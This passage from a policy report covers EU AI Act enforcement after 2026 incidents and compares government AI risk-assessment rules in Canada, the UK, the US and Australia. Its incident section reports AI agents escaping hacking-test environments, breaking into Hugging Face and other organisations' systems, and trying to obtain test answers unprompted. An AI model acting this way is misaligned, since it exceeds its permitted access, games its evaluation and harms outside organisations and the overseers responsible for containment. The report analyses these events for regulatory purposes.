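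These are useful questions, but Virkkunen's account of them leaves out the most important part of a risk assessment, which is how much risk the company will accept. A laboratory could have excellent security, generous access for evaluators and close monitoring, and still tolerate far too much expected damage from cyberattacks. The Office should already have some information about the risk companies accept, because signatories have to justify their limits in their Frameworks, but there is no public sign yet that it has challenged any of those limits.

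Reports of the AI Office's size differ because they count different teams. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official's figure of 145 staff in all, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, short of the 100 that the drafters of the Code called for.

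SaferAI estimates that about 35 people work on enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argues that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The staffing figures support her argument. If the 38 people in the safety team divided their time equally among 30 companies, each company would get little more than one official. With five companies, each would get seven or eight, enough to read a long Model Report properly and rerun some of the tests.

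The Office also has outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser (Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford), and confidential channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower channel could be especially valuable because the incidents of 2026 began inside companies' test environments, which no officials were monitoring.

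### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the agents had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and tried to get the test's answers, without any person telling them to.

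Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

Two more incidents involving OpenAI came to light after the summer. In May, its models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. In the spring, its agents had taken over a disused German wiki and filled it with their own messages.

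OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, which was reportable under the AI Act, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It did not file a report on the RubyGems incident, although the Act required one, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

OpenAI did file a serious-incident report on the wiki, which looks like the mildest of the three incidents. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), by an AI compliance consultant, goes through the legal definition and finds little that fits. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and chatter on a disused website is hardly serious harm to property. OpenAI may have filed anyway because it had just promised to disclose more, and a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

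A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 7 September that the report had arrived. He called such reports "not just a tick-box" and said that a provider has to be precise about what it will do next. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything in public. Neither Regnier nor OpenAI said when the company had filed the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether it did so "without undue delay".

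Bastians and Herbosch warn that companies may not have to report future incidents of this kind. The legal definition depends on harm, so an agent's escape may count only as a near miss if it causes no damage. This is a poor way to learn about loss of control, because the same containment failure could be reportable or not depending on where the agent went next. American law has a similar gap, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state laws would have required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach.

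### From voluntary documents to a possible investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their incidents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews, which broke the story, described the case as a first test of the EU's rules.

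Virkkunen discussed the incidents with the Scientific Panel in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the experts told her that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. They also said that more capable models tend to deviate further from what their designers intended.

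In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of them and had not found that either company broke the law.

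### The case that the Act does not cover tests

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models and systems before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents both happened during tests. Scannell therefore considers it clear that the Act does not cover the incidents, and told Euronews that the law "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing".

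The Act's wording supports him on several points. A company places a model on the market by supplying it, in the course of business, for distribution or use in the EU. OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense. The other trigger, "putting into service", applies to systems and can include a company's use of its own system. But that use must be in the EU and for the system's intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack another company. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has been put into service.

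The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act regulates. The Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data, such as trying out a medical system in a hospital. The incident involved Hugging Face's real servers, but OpenAI had planned to keep its agents away from the outside world. A court might extend the exception to failed attempts at isolation, since it would be odd for careless containment to give a company more protection than an open trial, but the definition makes this difficult.

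Soares also quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who points out that the AI Act is product legislation. Such laws regulate what companies sell. Other laws, such as those on workplace safety, computer crime and liability for damage, generally cover accidents that happen while a product is being developed.

### The case that it does

The Commission has offered three different arguments for its authority.

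It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The Commission's guidelines contain the same interpretation, and the Code requires signatories to test their models throughout development. Neither document is binding law, so neither settles the question, but the Act itself considerably supports this reading. Article 55 covers risks from developing a model, and the provider must evaluate the model before releasing it. The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 usually arises before training has finished. These rules would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release.

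A good counterargument is that a laboratory might breach Article 55 only when it releases a model without having dealt with the risks. Similarly, a carmaker that must crash-test a new car before selling it does not break that rule if it never sells the car, however badly the tests went. A model that its developer never meant to offer in the EU is even harder to bring under the Act. Even Farrell, whose analysis favours the lifecycle reading, finds a legal basis for overseeing Anthropic's Mythos only if the company plans to release it in the EU (summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*).

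The Commission also argued to MLex that using a model internally might itself count as placing it on the market. Recital 97 of the Act gives this argument some support. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties cover some internal uses. A model that writes the software behind a public chatbot could well be essential to a service. A model taking a hacking test is a much weaker example, unless the Commission can show that the break-in affected the rights of Hugging Face's users.

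The third argument is that a model's effects can make the Act enforceable. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Hugging Face breach did affect customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This approach is attractive as policy because it leaves ordinary research alone and allows enforcement when outsiders are harmed. It is still the weakest of the three arguments legally, because the duties depend on placing a model on the market, not on having an effect there.

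The comparison with a virus also suggests a problem with this approach. Governments inspect a laboratory's air filters before a virus escapes. If the AI Office can act only after a model escapes, it can punish poor containment but not prevent it.

The three arguments also conflict. If the duties apply from the start of training, the AI Office could enforce them during testing, but the official said it will not. A laboratory cannot tell from these statements whether officials may examine its test environment before something goes wrong. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, has asked the Commission to clarify its position. The Commission says it will assess each incident individually, which he considers "not enough for legal certainty".

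Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that escapes. Legislators may have left such a gap by accident, however, because they negotiated the text when companies tested chatbots far more often than autonomous hacking agents. Lagodinsky himself accepts that if the exemption is as broad as Scannell thinks, the EU will have to amend the Act.

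The lifecycle reading seems right about the duty to assess a model that is on its way to the EU market. Scannell has the stronger argument on whether an accident in a test is, by itself, a breach. Only the Court of Justice can settle these questions, and it can do so only if a company challenges a Commission decision.

### How the Commission could avoid the question

Some facts about the incidents may matter more than the theory. OpenAI's test involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one. Arnold and Llerena describe only the second as unreleased, but MLex refers to "unreleased models". If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI's tests of it are not exempt, because the exemption covers only what happens before release. OpenAI would then have to argue that the other model caused the breach.

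The duties already applied when the Hugging Face breach happened, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. OpenAI could object that it should not have to pay a penalty that did not exist at the time of the breach. The Commission would be safer relying on failures that continued after 2 August, such as not updating a risk assessment.

The Commission could build a case without settling the dispute over testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell upper-tier models in the EU and have signed the Code, which requires them to assess loss of control and to reconsider their conclusions after a serious incident. An escape in July is strong evidence about what the next model might do. If a company released that next model in September with the same containment and the same risk estimate as before, its assessment would be inadequate even if the July test was exempt. The companies' answers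 to the Commission's November questions about how they have changed their practices would provide the evidence for such a case.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also suggests checking whether the companies have kept their commitments under the Code. He thinks the AI Office's strongest power, ordering a company to withdraw a model, is limited because the company can say that it has already shut that model down and now uses another. Such an order would have even less effect on an unreleased model, which is not on the market. Pandit would like regulators to specify what else they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

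Bloomberg's sources describe a bolder approach, in which the Commission would treat the incidents themselves as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would address the real problem more directly, but the Commission could lose the whole case if the court agreed with Scannell.

Other laws may fill part of the gap. Gori mentions the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer defend itself by arguing that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether that defense should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape. The second approach seems clearly better for a company that tests how well its models can hack, since escape is one of the most foreseeable risks of that testing.

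### Criticism of the Commission's pace

Many critics want the Commission to move faster. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups asked it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation joined the request, expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained of Europe's silence after the Hugging Face breach.

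The open letter to the European Council, which demands that officials verify what developers declare, also asks the Commission to follow up its information requests by using the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to support the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed.

Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise. The procedural regulation supports his view of the powers, at least for released models. The office can demand a model's parameters and rerun a company's tests, so it has the legal means to check almost any claim in a Model Report. It is much less certain that 38 people can do this for more than a handful of models.

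The Commission says publicly that the existing rules are sufficient. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development so that safety research could catch up. Asked about this, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, nevertheless said that month she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss the pace of development. On enforcement, an official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

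The Commission has reasons to be cautious. A rushed decision that the court later annulled could weaken the AI Office for years, and four months is not long for an investigation. The Commission also faces political pressure, because most leading developers are American. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. But none of this explains why the Commission has not published a clear position on models in testing. It could do so without accusing anyone, and laboratories would know what to expect before the next incident.

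### Systems built on a provider's own model

The AI Office now has responsibilities for finished products as well as models. Article 75 of the AI Act, as originally passed, already let it supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. For such systems, the Office had all the powers of a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale comply with the law.

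The EU revised these arrangements through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission now describes the Office as responsible for systems offered by the provider of the underlying model and for systems integrated into very large platforms or search engines designated under the Digital Services Act. National authorities supervise most others. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for systems that EU institutions use.

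In the earlier example, the AI Office supervises the laboratory's model, and a national authority supervises the software firm's office assistant. If the laboratory sold its own assistant, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the assistant. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and its models, and because the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Either reason would be enough.

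For now, this responsibility mainly concerns the Act's bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, and its transparency rules, which require chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI. The rules for most high-risk systems apply later. A single supervisor is useful because many failures involve both the model and the product. If a chatbot manipulates its users, officials can examine the model's training and the product's design together, without two authorities each blaming the part that the other supervises. However, the arrangement also gives the same small office more work.

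The AI Office would supervise an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, but the problem of escaped agents remains because the exemption for testing before release covers systems, including agents, as well as models.

The Commission has also drafted the procedure that Articles 75c and 75d of the amended Act require for enforcing the rules on these systems. It covers, for example, access to the Commission's file and the time limits for imposing and collecting penalties. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, from 19 November 2026, broadly supports both parts and asks for equal treatment on procedural deadlines and better protection for third parties that give the Commission information.

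The second request matters because a small firm may depend on the company it reports. For example, a software firm that reports a laboratory's own assistant to the Commission could lose access to the model its business runs on if the laboratory finds out. The regulation for model providers deals with this partly by letting named outside lawyers and experts read the full file, while the accused company sees only redacted documents. As of late November, the Commission had adopted detailed rules for fining OpenAI over a model such as GPT-6 Astra, but its equivalent rules for ChatGPT were still a draft.

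## How governments assess their own use of AI, 2019 to 2026

Governments wrote risk-assessment rules for themselves before they wrote any for the developers of general-purpose models. Canada's date from 2019, six years before the EU's duties on model providers began to apply. The rules for governments apply at a later stage, when a department wants to use an existing model. Most are internal orders or advice, so a department that ignores them usually answers to its own government rather than to a court.

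### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions about people or related assessments. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as refusing a pension. A system is covered even if it only assists the official who decides. The directive does not cover an assistant that tidies up letters or any system still in a test environment.

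Before using a system, a department must fill in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The data account for 55 of those points, the effects on people for 52, the project for 22, the system for 17, the algorithm itself for 15 (less than a tenth of the total) and the type of decision for 8.

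Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal. If the department gets at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. If it gets fewer, it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Human involvement | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
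| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None required | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | None required | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The department's most senior official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The requirements in the table come from the directive before the government amended it on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records the amendment. The older text also requires a department to tell people about the system from Level II upwards, and to give its staff training courses from Level III. Under the current questionnaire, the type of review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

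In an invented example, a department wants software to recommend whether to grant a disability benefit. Its answers earn 11 points for the project, 9 for the system, 11 for the algorithm, 8 for the decision, 29 for effects on people and 24 for data. The total is 92 out of 169, or 54%, which is Level III. If the department also earns 62 points for safeguards, it passes the 80% mark and its score falls to 78.2, or 46%, which is Level II.

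With 61 points for safeguards, the system would have stayed at Level III. One point on a questionnaire can therefore determine whether a human has to make the final decision on a disabled person's income. This cut-off gives the project team, which fills in the questionnaire itself, a strong reason to find the extra point.

Expert review and publication are the main checks on this self-assessment. Reviewers can come from universities, other public bodies or private firms, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* adds campaign groups and trade unions. The department must publish the review or a summary, as well as the final results of the questionnaire in English and French.

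Outsiders can read actual assessments. One in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system for managing employment insurance work. The system scored 30 points for risk and 29 for safeguards on an older version of the questionnaire. This put it at Level I, so the department did not have to get an expert review or notify claimants.

Publication helps only if departments complete the assessments. In November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that departments send the Secretariat a signed summary of their compliance. The proposal suggests that the Secretariat did not reliably know which departments were following the rules, more than five years after they were issued.

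### Advice in the United Kingdom

The UK government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, is guidance for civil servants. It has ten principles and no scores, levels or compulsory signatures.

The Playbook advises departments to understand a general-purpose model's limits before using it, including its tendency to state false things fluently. They should keep sensitive information out of public chatbots, choose a simpler tool if one would do the job, and have people check high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Staff can't read every answer a chatbot gives the public before it is sent, so for these chatbots the Playbook puts more weight on testing beforehand and regular checks afterwards. It also advises teams to involve procurement colleagues early, since a contract can require a supplier to be open about its product.

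The Playbook's advice is sensible, and a small team could follow it without hiring a consultant. But departments are free to ignore it unless doing so breaches other law, such as data protection law. There are also no deadlines or waivers to track, so it is hard to know how many departments follow it.

### High-impact AI in the United States

American federal agencies have had binding instructions on managing AI risks since March 2024. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, replaced the original instructions in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Vought tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles, but keeps much of the risk management that the Biden administration introduced. The memorandum does not cover national security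 systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the risk practices.

Those practices apply only to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, access to public services, health, safety and critical infrastructure. The memorandum lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, such as deciding on benefits, detecting fraud against public programmes, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants.

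For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce the risks;
- complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs and the likely effects on privacy and civil rights;
- monitor performance and harm after deployment;
- train the staff who operate the AI;
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
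- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Someone inside the agency who did not work on the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these steps, and had to safely stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

An agency can also legitimately avoid these practices in three ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must reconfirm each waiver every year and report it to OMB. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. An official can also determine in writing that a use on the list is not high-impact, because the AI is not a principal basis for the decision.

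That last exemption has turned out to be the broadest. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that most AI in federal hiring is not high-impact, even when it evaluates individual applicants. OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's output, the official provides a separate justification for the decision.

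This argument has some merit, because an official who reads an application carefully and then agrees with a summary has made the decision herself. But suppose that AI ranks 500 applicants and the official reads only the top 20. Even if she chooses independently among those 20, the other 480 lose their chance because of the ranking. By OPM's own reasoning, the ranking should count as high-impact for them, but an agency in a hurry could easily overlook this. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that a tool can have a very significant effect on an outcome and still not be labeled high-impact.

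Canada avoids the problem by covering systems that merely assist a decision. The American definition is narrower, but it has the advantage of covering physical dangers unrelated to an administrative decision, such as a robot injuring someone.

### What American agencies had done by the deadline

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, so the United States has much better evidence of compliance than the other three countries. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 3,611, up 105% in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also counts more than 3,600 but puts the increase at 69% because it uses a higher total for 2024. Neither percentage measures real growth very well. For example, NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because the agency changed what it reports, as it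 told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Brookings found 445 high-impact uses, about 12% of the total. More than 85% of those already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Most agencies had filed these entries before the April deadline, so the figure is a better measure of how much work they had left than of how many broke the rules.

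When the deadline came, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for its 90 high-impact uses in operation, some of which help doctors read colonoscopy and breast examination results. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health, Commerce and Transportation had neither answered nor posted an update.

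FedScoop found hardly any waivers. In the clearest case, the Department of Energy waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not need a waiver because it had not classified the tool as high-impact.

Reclassification was far more common. The consolidated inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. The Department of Energy reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot around the deadline, which may well be correct for an office assistant. Some other cases are harder to accept. Brookings matched entries across two years and found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. One group of these helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. In the same matched set, 175 uses kept their status, so most agencies did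 not simply relabel their uses to avoid the practices. Still, an official who wants to avoid them has a reason to prefer reclassification, since a waiver needs the chief AI officer's personal approval and a yearly renewal.

Homeland Security published its update in July, three months late. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), outside experts reviewed the changes. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", which exempts it from most of the practices, although the department said the reader had been operational since September 2025. ICE also disclosed that its officers had used a translation tool for a year before the inventory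 listed it as operational. ICE had also retired a high-impact tool that scored immigrants on how likely they were to abscond. The department gave no reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new rules influenced the decision.

Auditors have found more basic failures. The Small Business Administration's inspector general reported in September that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency's managers insisted that a model they were piloting to flag fraudulent pandemic loans was not high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed. The memorandum supports the inspector general's view, because it lists fraud detection among the purposes presumed to be high-impact. The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory, so the public might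 never have heard about the disagreement without the audit.

Outsiders can learn little from even an accurate inventory. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* criticizes most descriptions for being only a single sentence long. OMB's guidance also has gaps. Congress's auditors (GAO, 2026) examined ten privacy challenges identified by experts and found that the guidance fully addressed only two.

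Staffing may become the bigger problem. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop after staff cuts. The memorandum requires human oversight for high-impact uses, and OPM's argument for exempting hiring tools assumes that an official has time to check the AI's work. If agencies lose the people who do the checking, both human oversight and OPM's argument for the exemption become much weaker.

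### Australia's new impact assessment

On 2 December 2025, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) released a new version of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, together with an assessment tool and advice on buying AI (DTA, 2025). The policy contains both mandatory requirements and recommendations.

Under the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* rules, an agency must check every new AI use against a list of criteria while designing the project, and record the result. A use that meets any criterion needs an impact assessment. Early experiments do not need one if they create no security or privacy risks, according to a summary by the Australian Computer Society, a professional body (ACS (2025)).

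With the assessment tool, an agency checks each use of AI against Australia's AI Ethics Principles, which include fairness, privacy and people's ability to challenge a decision, and then rates the risk. If the risk is high, a board or senior executive must govern the use and review it every year, and the agency must report the remaining risks to the Digital Transformation Agency, which therefore doesn't have to search public inventories for the riskiest uses. For medium risks, the policy only encourages extra oversight.

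Agencies have until December 2026, 12 months from the policy's start, to begin these assessments, so it is too early to judge the results. Their public statements show how far their preparations have progressed. The APS AI Tracker, a website that uses an AI model to summarise changes in these statements, found that most requirements were still "in development" at the Department of Social Services early in the year (APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*). The department also said that its AI did not deal directly with the public and that staff checked every output. In May, Geoscience Australia was still "working towards" the new version, according to APS AI Tracker's *Geoscience Australia*. The National Indigenous Australians Agency says it "will establish" an assessment approach (NIAA). The quality of an agency's statement may not reflect the quality of its assessments.

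### How these rules differ from developers' duties

The table compares developers' duties with the Canadian and American rules, which are the most detailed of the four.

| | Developers in the EU and California | Canadian departments | American agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they assess | A model and what it can do | A system that makes or supports decisions about people | A use whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action |
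| Which harms count | Large-scale risks in the EU; catastrophes in California | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems | Effects on rights, services, safety, infrastructure and strategic assets |
| Who decides what is acceptable | The company, though the EU's AI Office can reject its limits | The department; senior approval from Level III | The official who signs the assessment |
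| What they publish | At most summaries in the EU; frameworks and summaries in California | The final results of each assessment | An inventory, and summaries of waivers and determinations |
| Sanction | Fines; the EU can also take a model off the market | Any measure that the Treasury Board considers appropriate under financial administration law | The agency must stop the use |

Assessments of governments' own AI use and assessments of the most capable AI systems cover harms that hardly overlap. Wrongly refusing one person a disability benefit matters in a Canadian assessment but is far too small to count as a catastrophe in California. A benefits office has no reason to ask whether the model in its software could help someone make a nerve agent, and it has no staff who could find out.

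The two sets of rules are more alike on acceptable risk than the table suggests, because both largely let the people who want to go ahead decide how much risk is too much. Officials have no sales targets, but they may still be under pressure to go ahead, for example when a minister has promised to clear a backlog of 100,000 claims. The EU's Code normally requires outside evaluators to test a new model, whereas American agencies can use one of their own employees as the independent reviewer, and Canada requires expert review only at Level II and above.

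Canada is better than any of the others at publishing its assessments. Canadians can read the scored assessment of a system that sorts benefit claims, while Europeans can read at most a summary of the assessment of a far more powerful model.

American agencies must stop any AI use that does not comply, which looks stricter than a fine, but each agency judges its own compliance. The Department of Homeland Security kept high-impact tools running for months after the deadline without showing publicly that they met the requirements. Fining the department might not help, since the money would only move from one part of the government to another. Inspectors general are a more promising remedy, because they can examine an agency's files without relying on the agency to decide what is relevant.

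### When the department does everything right

Suppose the Canadian benefits department from the earlier example buys its software from a firm that built it on a laboratory's general-purpose model. The department fills in the questionnaire honestly, but some questions concern how the algorithm reaches its outputs, whether it will keep learning, and how it uses characteristics such as sex or disability. The firm doesn't know the answers, and the laboratory won't disclose them.

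If the department doesn't know an answer, the questionnaire's instructions require it to select the option with the lowest score. For questions about safeguards, this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for protection it cannot prove. For questions about risk, it can make the system look safer than it is. If the true answers would have added 8 points, a department following the instructions scores 84 (just under 50%) instead of 92, and the system drops from Level III to Level II.

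The American rules handle missing information better. An agency without access to the model, code or data must test in other ways, such as by querying the service and studying the answers, or by sending test data to the vendor. It could submit pairs of claims that are identical except for the applicant's age and see whether the recommendations differ. This should reveal common faults, but rare ones are harder to find. If the model makes a serious error in one claim out of 5,000, a test with 1,000 claims has an 82% chance of missing it. In a programme with 200,000 claims a year, that error would affect about 40 people. The agency would need to test about 15,000 claims to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

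The laboratory might already know about the fault from its own tests or from another customer. Whether it has to tell anyone depends on the document:

- It must supply some information to firms that build on its model. The AI Act requires documentation for them on the model and its training data, except for open-source models below the upper tier. The department gets this only if the firm passes it on, and a department outside the EU cannot count on it at all.
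- It must publish a little. This includes a summary of training content in the EU and, for the largest developers, a safety framework and a report with each new model in California. A department anywhere can read these, but they concern copyright and catastrophes, and will contain next to nothing about disability claims.
- It may withhold the rest from the department. This includes the parameters, the source code, the training data and the full test results. The EU's AI Office receives the complete Model Report and reports of serious incidents, but the laboratory does not have to share either with its customers.

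The American impact assessment requires a summary of the data used to train the AI, but an agency that buys a commercial model can only repeat what the vendor has disclosed. This is common. According to Brookings, contractors had a part in 72% of the fully operational uses for which agencies said who had developed them. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a significant modification requires a new assessment, but a department cannot start one if nobody tells it that the laboratory has replaced the model.

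A contract can fill some of these gaps. The older text of Canada's directive requires a department that uses proprietary software to keep the right to inspect and test every released version when necessary for an audit or investigation, and to bring in outside auditors. The current questionnaire instructs departments to get legal advice on trade secrets, which may limit this access. The American memorandum recommends that agencies record a product's known limits and the origin of its training data. A large buyer can usefully insist on such terms, but the department's contract is with the software firm, which can hand over only what the laboratory has given it.

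## What the AI Act asks of public authorities, 2024 to 2027

The EU's AI Act is a statute that public authorities such as welfare offices and police forces have to follow, and a separate authority enforces it. The Canadian and American rules, by contrast, are instructions that governments give themselves. The Act bans some uses of AI, and from 2 December 2027 it will also impose duties on authorities that use high-risk systems.

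### Which uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, lists high-risk purposes in eight areas. The table covers the purposes that matter most to authorities. Others concern biometrics, schools, employment and critical infrastructure, so a city council could also come under the Act as an employer or water supplier.

| Area | High-risk purposes | Similar purposes that are not on the list |
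|---|---|---|
| Benefits and services | Evaluating who is eligible for essential benefits or healthcare; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them; sorting emergency calls | Explaining how to apply |
| Policing | Assessing the risk that someone will become a victim or commit a crime; lie detection; judging the reliability of evidence; profiling people during investigations | Administrative checks by tax and customs offices |
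| Migration | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; lie detection; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people | Checking that a travel document is genuine |
| Justice | Helping a court to research facts and law and apply the law to a case | Removing names from published judgments |
| Elections | Influencing the result of a vote or how people vote | Organising a campaign's logistics |

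Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things like their health, finances or behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of software that combines restraining orders, social services records and other data to estimate how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in. Because it profiles people, this software is always high-risk, even though its purpose is to protect the victim.

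The Act gave the European Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out for consultation in May and were still a draft in August.

### From drafting letters to ranking claimants

Suppose a welfare office buys the software firm's assistant from the earlier examples and uses it to draft letters. Officials decide each claim, and the assistant puts the decision into clear language. Annex III does not list this purpose.

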